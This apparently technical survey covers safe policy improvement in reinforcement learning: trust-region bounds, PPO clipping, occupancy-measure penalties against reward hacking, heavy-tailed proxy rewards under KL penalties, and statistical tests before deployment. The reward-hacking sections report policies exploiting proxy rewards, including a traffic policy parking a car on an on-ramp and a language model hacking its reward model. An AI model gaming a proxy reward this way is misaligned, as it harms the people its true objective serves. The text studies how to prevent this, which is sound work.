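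*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) prove that limiting the average to d is still enough to bound the fall in return, which is at most √(2d)·γB/(1 − γ)². With d = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and B = 0.1, this bound is 140, which is no help in a task with a maximum return of 1.

Errors in the advantages weaken the guarantee further. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for biased advantages in which the guaranteed gain falls by twice the largest bias, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a largest bias of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.2.

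PPO drops the limit on the KL divergence as well. Schulman and colleagues describe its clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped one, but the unclipped objective is only an estimate of the gain in the old policy's states. Clipping also doesn't keep the policy close to the old one, as Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, show in two ways:

- The ratio of new to old probability can leave the clipping range. Clipping removes an action's own gradient once its ratio is too high, but updates for other actions change the same network and can push the ratio higher. With an upper limit of 1.2, Wang and colleagues measured ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks.
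- The KL divergence can be infinite even when the ratio stays in range. Suppose π pulls with probability 0.5, and twists or pushes with probability 0.25 each. If the data contain only a pull, a new policy that pulls and twists with probability 0.5 each has a ratio of exactly 1 on that data. But it never pushes, so the KL divergence is infinite.

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that once clipping has set an action's gradient to zero, that gradient can't bring the policy back.

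Measured updates are far larger than the theory allows. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports KL divergences of 0.0038 to 0.0092 for TRPO and 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO. The smallest of these is about 1,500 times the limit in the numerical example, though the limit depends on the task.

However, large updates often work well. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) tested PPO on the one-legged robot Hopper. The standard version, with ten passes over each batch, repeatedly broke its ratio limit but outperformed a version with one pass, which stayed within the limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also cites a theory called mirror learning, under which PPO's objective has an improvement guarantee. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and an exact solution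 to each update's optimisation problem, so it doesn't cover PPO as used in practice.

*HexIt* (2026) used PPO and two related methods to train policies to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks, with three rounds of training for each method. All of them ended up worse than the policy they started from, both on the 64 training shapes and on 64 others. Some runs stopped each round's updates once the KL divergence exceeded 0.05. These runs made only 20 of a possible 1,000 updates per round, but by the third round they had still lost between a third and more than half of their successes. The experiment was small, but it shows that a limit that looks cautious doesn't ensure improvement.

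### Newer bounds and checks

The bound is even looser for language models, which choose thousands of tokens (pieces of words) in a row. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in the estimated gain. This allowed error grows with the square of the response length. Li and colleagues derive bounds that grow more slowly, some only in proportion to the length when the total divergence over the response stays fixed.

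For a total divergence of 0.01, the new bounds reduce the possible error to 8.2, or to 4.1 with further information about the change in probabilities. Both values exceed the maximum reward of 1, so the bounds guarantee nothing in this example. Under the formula that gives 8.2, reducing the possible error to 0.1 requires making the per-token limit and the total divergence both about 80 times smaller.

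Li and colleagues also propose dropping a whole response from training if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large. They argue that dropping single tokens isn't enough, because it leaves the divergence between the two policies unchanged. The same objection seems to apply to dropping whole responses.

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) derives another bound, linear in the number of steps, from the fact that the difference between two probability distributions has a maximum. The linear bound is better for large updates or long tasks, and the quadratic one for small updates.

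Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, change how the algorithm estimates values instead of limiting the update. Each new estimate must be at least as high as the last one in every state, but low enough that one more step of the value calculation wouldn't reduce it. They prove that such estimates never exceed the policy's true values, which gives a lower bound that never falls. The policy itself can still get worse. For example, if a baseline is worth 0.6 and its lower bound is 0.3, the next policy could be worth 0.4 without violating the theorem. The theorem guarantees that the policy does at least as well as the baseline only if the first lower bound equals the baseline's true value. The version for neural networks replaces the strict conditions with penalties, though its estimates stayed below the true values in the paper's experiments.

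A simpler option is to check each update afterwards. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the average reward on a fresh batch with the recent average, then reinforces the previous update if the reward rose and suppresses it if the reward fell. This check includes the new states that G leaves out. But the check happens after the policy has changed, and noise in a single batch can hide a small drop in reward.

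### Starting from the baseline

If π₀ is the baseline and no update lowers the task return, then

J(π₀) ≤ J(π₁) ≤ J(π₂) ≤ …

and the designer can stop at any point with a policy that is at least as good as the baseline. Unlike HEPO's constraint, this needs no second policy and no multiplier.

But this guarantees a policy no worse than the baseline only if training starts from the baseline. HEPO's policy starts untrained, so the guarantee would show only that it ends up no worse than an untrained network. If the baseline is a hand-written controller, the designer must first train a network to copy it. If the controller opens the drawer 60% of the time and the copy only 57%, the final policy is guaranteed to succeed only 57% of the time.

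Small errors also add up. If each update can lower the return by 0.001, then 100 updates can lower it by 0.1. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the policy worse, the probability of at least one bad update in 100 is 63%.

A policy that never changes also satisfies the guarantee, so a baseline that never opens the drawer may never improve without a heuristic.

### When the advantages come from a shaped reward

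An update guarantee covers the return for the reward used to compute the advantages. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode, potential-based shaping preserves differences in return, so the guarantee also covers the task return. Shaping lowers both the action value and the state value by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, doesn't change. G, A_max, C and the whole bound therefore stay the same. In practice, shaping can still make the errors in the estimated advantages larger or smaller.

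For a general heuristic, the guarantee doesn't transfer. If an update doesn't lower J + λH, all we know about the task return is that

J(π′) ≥ J(π) − λ(H(π′) − H(π))

The task return J can therefore fall by as much as λ times the rise in the heuristic return H. The opener has a task return of 0.61 and a heuristic return of at most 22, while the hoverer has a task return of 0 and a heuristic return of about 82. Suppose λ = 1 and each of ten updates shifts a tenth of the episodes from opening to hovering. Each update raises J + H by about 6, as guaranteed, but lowers J by 0.061. After all ten updates, the arm never opens the drawer.

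A heuristic can also loosen the bound. If it raises the largest advantage from 1 to 60, C rises from 39,600 to about 2.4 million.

We suggest a way to keep the guarantee, though we know of no test of it. The trust-region bound holds for any new policy, however the algorithm found it, so a designer could train on the heuristic but accept an update only if G − C·D_max, calculated from the task reward alone, is at least zero. The heuristic would then affect only which updates the algorithm tries.

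When the task reward is rare, this check would usually reject every update. If the data contain no successes, the estimated G is zero, and the penalty for any change to the policy exceeds it. A policy that never opens the drawer has no task return to lose, so the designer could skip the check until successes appear. From then on, the check would allow only tiny updates, and relaxing it to speed up training would give up the guarantee.

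## Staying close to a trusted policy when the true reward cannot be measured

The guarantees so far compare policies on the task return J, so the designer must be able to measure J. Suppose the cabinet's owner wants the drawer opened without wearing out its rails, and the wear shows only after months of use. During training, the arm can learn only from a proxy reward, such as how far the drawer has slid, and nobody can check whether J(π) ≥ J(baseline). The designer can still keep the new policy close to a trusted baseline. How close it has to stay depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

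### Reward hacking relative to a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines an r-correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the baseline visits, weighted by the baseline's normalised occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the baseline.

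In one test environment, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is minus the average commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy parks a car on the on-ramp, which speeds up traffic on the highway while the cars stuck behind the parked one never arrive.

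This definition is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability, because the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong where the baseline never goes. It also covers rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.8.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards, each with its baseline average subtracted and then divided by its standard deviation under the baseline. The proxy splits into two parts:

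Z̃ = rZ + U

The first part follows the true reward. Over the baseline's behaviour, the remainder U has mean zero, is uncorrelated with Z, and has variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². At r = 0.8, U accounts for 36% of the proxy's variance.

Under a new policy π, the averages of Z and Z̃ are the true gain and the proxy gain over the baseline, in standard deviations. Averaging both sides gives

proxy gain = r × true gain + E_π[U]

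The risk is that π has raised only U. Since U averages zero under the baseline, E_π[U] can grow only if π visits different pairs, or the same pairs with different frequencies. Writing μ_π and μ_b for the occupancy measures of π and the baseline, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[U] = Σ (μ_π − μ_b)·U ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_b)²/μ_b

where both sums run over all state-action pairs. Rearranging produces the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

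true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The theorem requires π to visit only pairs that the baseline also visits, since χ² is otherwise infinite. χ² also increases more when π spends extra time in states the baseline rarely visits. If π raises the share of time in some state from 10% to 20%, χ² is about 0.11, but if it raises the share from 1% to 20%, χ² is about 3.65.

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² = 1. When χ² = 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. Multiplying a true gain by the standard deviation of the true reward and by 1/(1 − γ) converts it to a gain in discounted return. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a true gain of 0.5 adds 10 to the discounted return.

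The case χ² = 1 is as favourable as possible, because Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds are:

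| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The newer bound is never lower than the older one, but both reach zero at the same point, where (proxy gain)² = (1 − r²)χ². The newer bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking in any additional case.

Both bounds apply to any training reward that correlates positively with the true reward. A designer can therefore include a heuristic reward in the proxy, provided that r and the standard deviation refer to the combined reward.

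### Why the distance must include states

The trust-region bound for single updates measures changes in action probabilities, so it needs a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² to account for their later effects. An occupancy measure already includes those effects.

In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues' proof of this point, r = 0.8 and the baseline spends 90% of its time in states where the true and proxy rewards agree. It spends 5% in a good state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and 5% in a bad state, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 1. At each step in the good state, the baseline has a 1% probability of moving to the bad state, and it can't return. A new policy raises this probability to 2%.

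At γ = 0.99, the share of time spent in the good state falls from 5% to 3.3%. The true reward falls by 0.033 per step on average, and the proxy rises by the same amount. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.00013, so a penalty on this divergence would need a weight above 250 to outweigh the proxy gain. The occupancy penalty in the theorem is 0.6 × √0.011 ≈ 0.063, which is already larger than the proxy gain of 0.033.

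As γ approaches 1, smaller changes in action probabilities are enough to shift the states a policy visits by the same amount. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to show that no penalty on changes in action probabilities, from a broad family that includes KL and χ², can guarantee improvement in every task. For any such penalty, there is a task where some policy scores higher than the baseline on the penalised proxy but has a lower true return.

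The two kinds of distance are the same for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They can differ once the model holds a conversation or uses tools.

### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

The program can't calculate occupancy measures directly in a large task. Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates their ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell which policy produced a given state-action pair. Each round has four steps:

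1. The new policy and the baseline each collect the same number of trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on both sets. With perfect training, its output d(s, a) is log(μ_π/μ_b).
3. The program estimates χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's data.
4. PPO trains the new policy on the proxy reward minus (β/√χ²)·(e^d − 1), where β is the penalty weight.

The theorem sets β to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1 and r = 0.8, then β = 0.6. With χ² = 1, a pair that π visits four times as often as the baseline does gets a penalty of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and a pair it visits half as often gets a bonus of 0.3.

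Because the penalty grows with e^d, a few extreme outputs can destabilise training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip it, and training without clipping failed with numerical errors. But the penalty should be unlimited for a pair that the baseline never visits, and clipping caps it, so a high enough reward can outweigh it. The discriminator may also fail to recognise such pairs. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited them, and attributed this to the small number of discriminator updates in each round. More updates greatly reduced these visits. However, estimating the ratios accurately takes a lot of data. In their error bound, the part due to sampling shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

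### Results in five environments

Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three other control tasks and a language model:

- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
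- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants in a small grid world. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.

The traffic baseline imitates a standard model of human driving, the glucose baseline imitates a standard insulin controller, and the pandemic baseline imitates a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The tomato baseline was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of acting at random. The table shows the median true return over five runs, at the penalty weight reported for each method. Higher returns are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

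| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
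| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its baseline. Action penalties prevented this, but on the pandemic and glucose tasks only occupancy penalties brought real improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues write that occupancy penalties consistently did better than action penalties. This is slightly too strong, since the state χ² penalty was the worst of the six on traffic. The tomato figures for the two occupancy KL penalties are also not their best. The full results include 7.62 for state KL, which is still well below 9.07.

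The best penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the baseline policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task.

These results depend on choosing the penalty weight that gives the best true return, which a designer in this situation couldn't measure. In the traffic environment, half the best weight for the state-action χ² penalty gave a median of −1.35 but a standard deviation of 30, so at least one run must have collapsed. A quarter of the best weight gave −54.

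The experiments also don't follow the theorem closely. When β equals the proxy's standard deviation, the penalty is at least as large as any possible proxy gain, so no policy can score higher than the baseline on the penalised objective. Yet training with the state-action χ² penalty at this weight changed the tomato return from 5.86 to 7.99 and the glucose return from −72.6 to −113.3. Either the estimated penalty differs from the one in the theorem, or training failed to maximise the objective.

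The language-model test used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and, as the proxy, a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, although it can also be hacked under strong enough optimization. The χ² penalty kept the median above the baseline over a 100-fold range of weights, from 0.0008 to 0.08. The KL penalty did so at only two of the nine weights tested.

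Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' responses with the baseline's. Across five runs, the models trained with χ² regularization won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons. Those trained with KL regularization won 11.9% to 53.8%, with the low end coming from a run that hacked the proxy reward. The medians were close (52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL), so the main benefit of χ² was reliability.

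### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

If a response becomes 1,000 times more likely, the KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that factor, 6.9, while χ² uses the full 1,000.

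Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a heavy-tailed proxy reward can make the KL penalty useless. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as you like.

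Their construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. For example, suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The table shows two ways to raise the average by 15:

| Rewards made more common | Chance before | Chance after | KL | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 316 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 3,162 |

If these extreme rewards are errors, the new model is hardly better than the original, since at least 99% of its responses have the same distribution as before. Switching from action probabilities to occupancy measures doesn't help, because the problem lies in KL itself, but a χ² penalty does help here. The standard deviation of this reward is about 0.87, so at r = 0.8 the penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is at least 160, far more than the gain of 15. The theorem requires the proxy to have finite variance,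 but not light tails.

If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small proxy gain. If they are also independent of true quality, optimising the proxy improves true quality. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each response's probability under the trusted policy by e^(reward/β), up to a constant. When the reward is true quality plus an independent error, this factor splits into one for quality and one for error, so lowering β raises the average of both. If quality and error have the same normal distribution, half of any proxy gain is a gain in true quality.

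Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Most of the reward distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that one model overrated. The highest-scoring input they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Even if heavy tails exist, training may not find the policies that exploit them.

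Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either, because the errors can depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the proxy is noisy for middling responses and exact for all others. Selecting for higher and higher proxy scores then mostly picks middling responses that the proxy overrates. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell as training continued in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues.

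*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests the effect of heavy tails by adding artificial ones to the proxy reward. Under a KL penalty, the reward used for evaluation first rose with the proxy and then fell. The relationship between the two rewards was steadier under higher-order Rényi divergences, which put more weight on large probability ratios. This fits the case for χ², because the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²).

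### The correlation is unknown

The designer needs r to set the penalty, but calculating r requires the true reward. One option is to estimate r by having experts score a random sample of the baseline's behaviour. If 100 independent scores give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of 1, the largest χ² that still rules out a loss is 2.78 at r = 0.8 but only 2.05 at the lower end of the interval.

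Such a sample gives little information about rare behaviour. If the baseline visits a state once in a million steps, 100 scores will almost certainly miss it, and a large error there can make the true r much lower than the measured one. Expert scores also don't help with the drawer if nobody can tell from a single pull how much it wears the rails.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid using the true reward. They train policies for several values of r and select the policy with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of r range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. These values are assumed rather than measured, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the real correlation is lower. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

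Their method, which trains on the sharper bound, had better worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the test used the same worst case and the same r as training. The test also left out trajectories that visited pairs the baseline never visits, where the worst case is unlimited. A better test used 1,000 possible true rewards, sampled at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic environments, their method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

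A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking, which rules out implausible worst cases. It also shows which feature weights would hurt the policy most, so the designer knows which part of the proxy to fix. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features outside the known set.

### Good policies that the penalty blocks

A penalty for distance also discourages real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a task where some policy beats the baseline on both the proxy and true rewards without visiting new state-action pairs. Yet their lower bound on the improvement in true reward is never above zero in that task. The designer can avoid reward hacking there by keeping the baseline, but can't certify any improvement with this bound.

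*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests how often this kind of problem arises in four grid worlds. It compares a safe policy, a hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and a better policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, the better policy did not rank above both of the others at any penalty weight.

For example, suppose the safe policy has a proxy return of 5, the better policy 6 and the hacking policy 20, and their distances from the safe policy are 0, 4 and 5. The better policy scores higher than the safe one only if the weight on distance is below 0.25, and higher than the hacking one only if the weight is above 14. No weight meets both conditions, so the safe policy or the hacking one is always selected.

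A better proxy reward or a better baseline can ease this conflict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a penalised policy approaches the best true return only if the baseline or the proxy is good enough, and that lowering the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors again. The paper therefore uses feedback to correct the proxy. In the grid-world example, lowering the hacking policy's proxy return from 20 to 4 would make the better policy score highest at any penalty weight below 0.25.

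## Testing the improvement before deployment

If the designer can measure the task return, they can test whether the trained policy beats the baseline, deploy it if it passes, and keep the baseline if it fails. The designer picks an error probability δ in advance, such as 0.05, and chooses a test that a policy no better than the baseline has at most a probability δ of passing. This guarantee holds for any policy, including one trained with HEPO, one trained with a badly chosen λ, or a hand-written controller.

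The test limits the chance of passing a policy that is no better than the baseline to at most δ. It can still reject a better policy, and the share of deployed policies that are no improvement can be larger than δ. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates, of which 10 are better than the baseline and always pass. At δ = 0.05, up to 4.5 of the other 90 will pass on average, so almost a third of the deployed policies could be no improvement. If good candidates are rare, a smaller δ is worth the extra testing.

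### Fresh test episodes

The most direct test is to run both policies in the same n situations, matching the drawer and starting position within each pair of episodes. For each pair, let D be 1 if only the new policy opens the drawer, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of D is the new policy's observed lead in success rate, and its expected value is the true lead.

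Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. For values between −1 and 1, it gives

P(observed lead − true lead ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2)

If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the true lead is at most zero, so the probability of observing a lead of t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

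n = 2 ln(1/δ)/t²

A lead of 5 percentage points at δ = 0.05 requires 2 × 2.996/0.0025, or about 2,397 pairs. A lead of 1 point requires about 60,000.

The formula refers to the observed lead. If the true lead is exactly 5 points, the observed lead is below 5 about half the time, and a test with 2,397 pairs then rejects the new policy even though it is better. At the same true lead, if the policies disagree in a quarter of the pairs, about 3,800 pairs give the new policy a 90% chance of passing.

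Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of D, so it has to allow for the possibility that one policy succeeds exactly when the other fails. In practice, both policies usually open the easy drawers and fail on the hard ones. Suppose only the new policy succeeds in 15% of pairs and only the baseline in 10%. For this lead of 5 points, the number of pairs needed at δ = 0.05 is:

| Method | Pairs |
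|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2,397 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance | about 1,330 |
| Exact sign test | about 320 |

The sign test ignores the pairs with equal results and computes the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as favourably. With 320 pairs, the split is 48 to 32, and the probability is just under 0.05.

The sign test has an even larger advantage when success is rare. Suppose that in 4,000 pairs, the new policy alone succeeds in 12 and the baseline alone succeeds in 4, a lead of 0.2 percentage points. The new policy passes the sign test, because 16 flips of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads only 3.8% of the time. Confirming the same lead with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million pairs.

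Pairing helps with tests that account for how often the policies agree, but not with Hoeffding's inequality. If the two policies run in unrelated episodes, the inequality requires only 1,199 episodes per policy for a lead of 5 points, because independent results rule out the worst case.

All these tests assume that the pairs are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will be deployed. A test in simulation certifies an improvement only in the simulator, because a real drawer may stick in ways that the simulator doesn't model.

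### Repeated tests and the best of many candidates

The guarantee covers one test of a policy that the designer chose without looking at the test data. Suppose training produces 20 saved policies, each with a true success rate of 60%, the same as the baseline. If the designer runs each for 100 episodes, the best one will score about 69% on average, by luck. If the designer tests each policy independently with an error probability of exactly 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

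The simplest solution is to pick the best policy with one batch of episodes and test it on a new batch. Alternatively, the designer can test all k candidates at an error probability of δ/k each (a Bonferroni correction), which keeps the total error probability at most δ even if the tests share data. With 20 candidates and Hoeffding's inequality, the designer needs 4,794 pairs per candidate for a lead of 5 points, twice as many as for a single candidate.

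Checking the results repeatedly causes the same problem. If a tester looks after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as the new policy passes, each look is another chance for it to pass by luck. If the policies are equally good and the tester checks after every pair, with no limit on the number of pairs, the new policy is certain to pass eventually. The designer can avoid this by fixing the number of pairs in advance or by dividing δ among a planned number of looks. With ten looks, a lead of 5 points needs about 4,240 pairs to pass. Another option is a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every sample size at once.

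Retraining after a failed test and retesting on the same episodes weakens the guarantee, because the earlier result has influenced the new policy. Each new attempt needs fresh data or a share of δ set aside for it.

### Testing with logged data alone

Sometimes running an untested policy is too dangerous or expensive, and the designer has only records of the baseline at work. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a test for this case, usually called HCPI. It has four steps:

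1. The program puts a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for a single candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the required level, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

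HCPI estimates the candidate's return by reweighting episodes logged under the baseline. For each step of an episode, it divides the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the baseline's probability of taking it. The product of these ratios is the episode's importance weight. Multiplying each episode's return by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, provided the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

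In the pull-and-twist example, the baseline chose each action half the time. A pull opened the drawer with probability 0.8 and a twist with probability 0.2. For a candidate that pulls 90% of the time, each recorded pull has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each twist a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 100 logged attempts include 40 successful pulls and 10 successful twists, the estimate is (40 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2)/100 = 0.74, which is the candidate's true return.

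Over many steps, the products become extreme. If an episode contains 20 such choices, a typical one with ten pulls and ten twists has a weight of about 0.00004, while an episode with 20 pulls has a weight of about 127,000. The weights still average 1, but their average square is 1.64²⁰ ≈ 19,800. Dividing the number of logged episodes by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of direct test episodes, so 10,000 logged episodes provide less information than one run of the candidate. A candidate that pulls only 60% of the time has an average squared weight of just 2.2, so small changes are easier to certify than large ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that the data needed by such methods grow exponentially with the length of the task.

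HCPI calculates the lower bound with a method its developers had published in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The method scales returns to between 0 and 1 and caps each weighted return at c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. One term in the allowance for error is 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). With n = 10,000 test episodes and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.009 for c = 10 and 0.086 for c = 100. A lower cap reduces the term but discards more of the candidate's successes.

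Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. These need less data, but their error rate can exceed δ. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the program found an improvement with 900 logged episodes using the exact bound. With cross-validation to keep the search from overfitting, it needed only 400. When the program kept collecting data with the policies it had approved, it found improvements with as few as 50 episodes using the bootstrap. With each of the three bounds, it wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the permitted 5%.

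HCPI compares the candidate with a fixed number, which in the experiments was an estimate of the baseline's return. That estimate may be too low by chance. A designer can allow for this by splitting δ between the bounds on the two policies. If the baseline succeeded in 600 of 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.025 puts its true success rate below 64.3%. The candidate's lower bound, also calculated at 0.025, should then exceed 64.3%.

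*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally understated the risk of repeated use. It gave 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds of improvement. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the limit is 50% instead of 10%.

For repeated use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a version that also keeps old test data to make later tests more powerful. Reusing these data introduces bias, because they influenced which policies ran afterwards and so which candidates the search found. Thomas and colleagues argue that this bias is small, but the exact guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

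### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Another approach is to build a model of the task from the logs and let the new policy differ from the baseline only where the model has enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) lays the groundwork with a method that seeks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across all environments consistent with the data. The baseline is one of the options and has a gain of zero, so the largest worst-case gain can't be negative. However, Laroche and colleagues point out that solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable.

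Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses a simple rule. If the logs contain an action in a state fewer than N_min times, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever action has the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N_min times in that state. Suppose the baseline visited a state 1,000 times and pulled 600 times, twisted 380 times and pushed 20 times. With N_min = 100, the new policy still pushes 2% of the time, even if all 20 pushes succeeded. It gives the other 98% to pulling or twisting, whichever has the higher estimated value.

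With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's task return is at least J(π_b) − ζ, where π_b is the baseline and

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − [Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_b)]

V_max is the largest possible size of the return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The square-root term allows for errors in the model, and the bracket is the model's predicted improvement. If the predicted improvement is larger than the square-root term, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline. If it is smaller, the new policy could be worse.

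The allowance is usually very large. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 209/√N_min. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a threshold N_min of about 4.4 million observations for each action that SPIBB is allowed to change. At N_min = 200, the allowance is about 15, in a task where no policy can beat another by more than 2. The designer can raise the threshold, but if the data contain too few observations to meet it, SPIBB returns the baseline.

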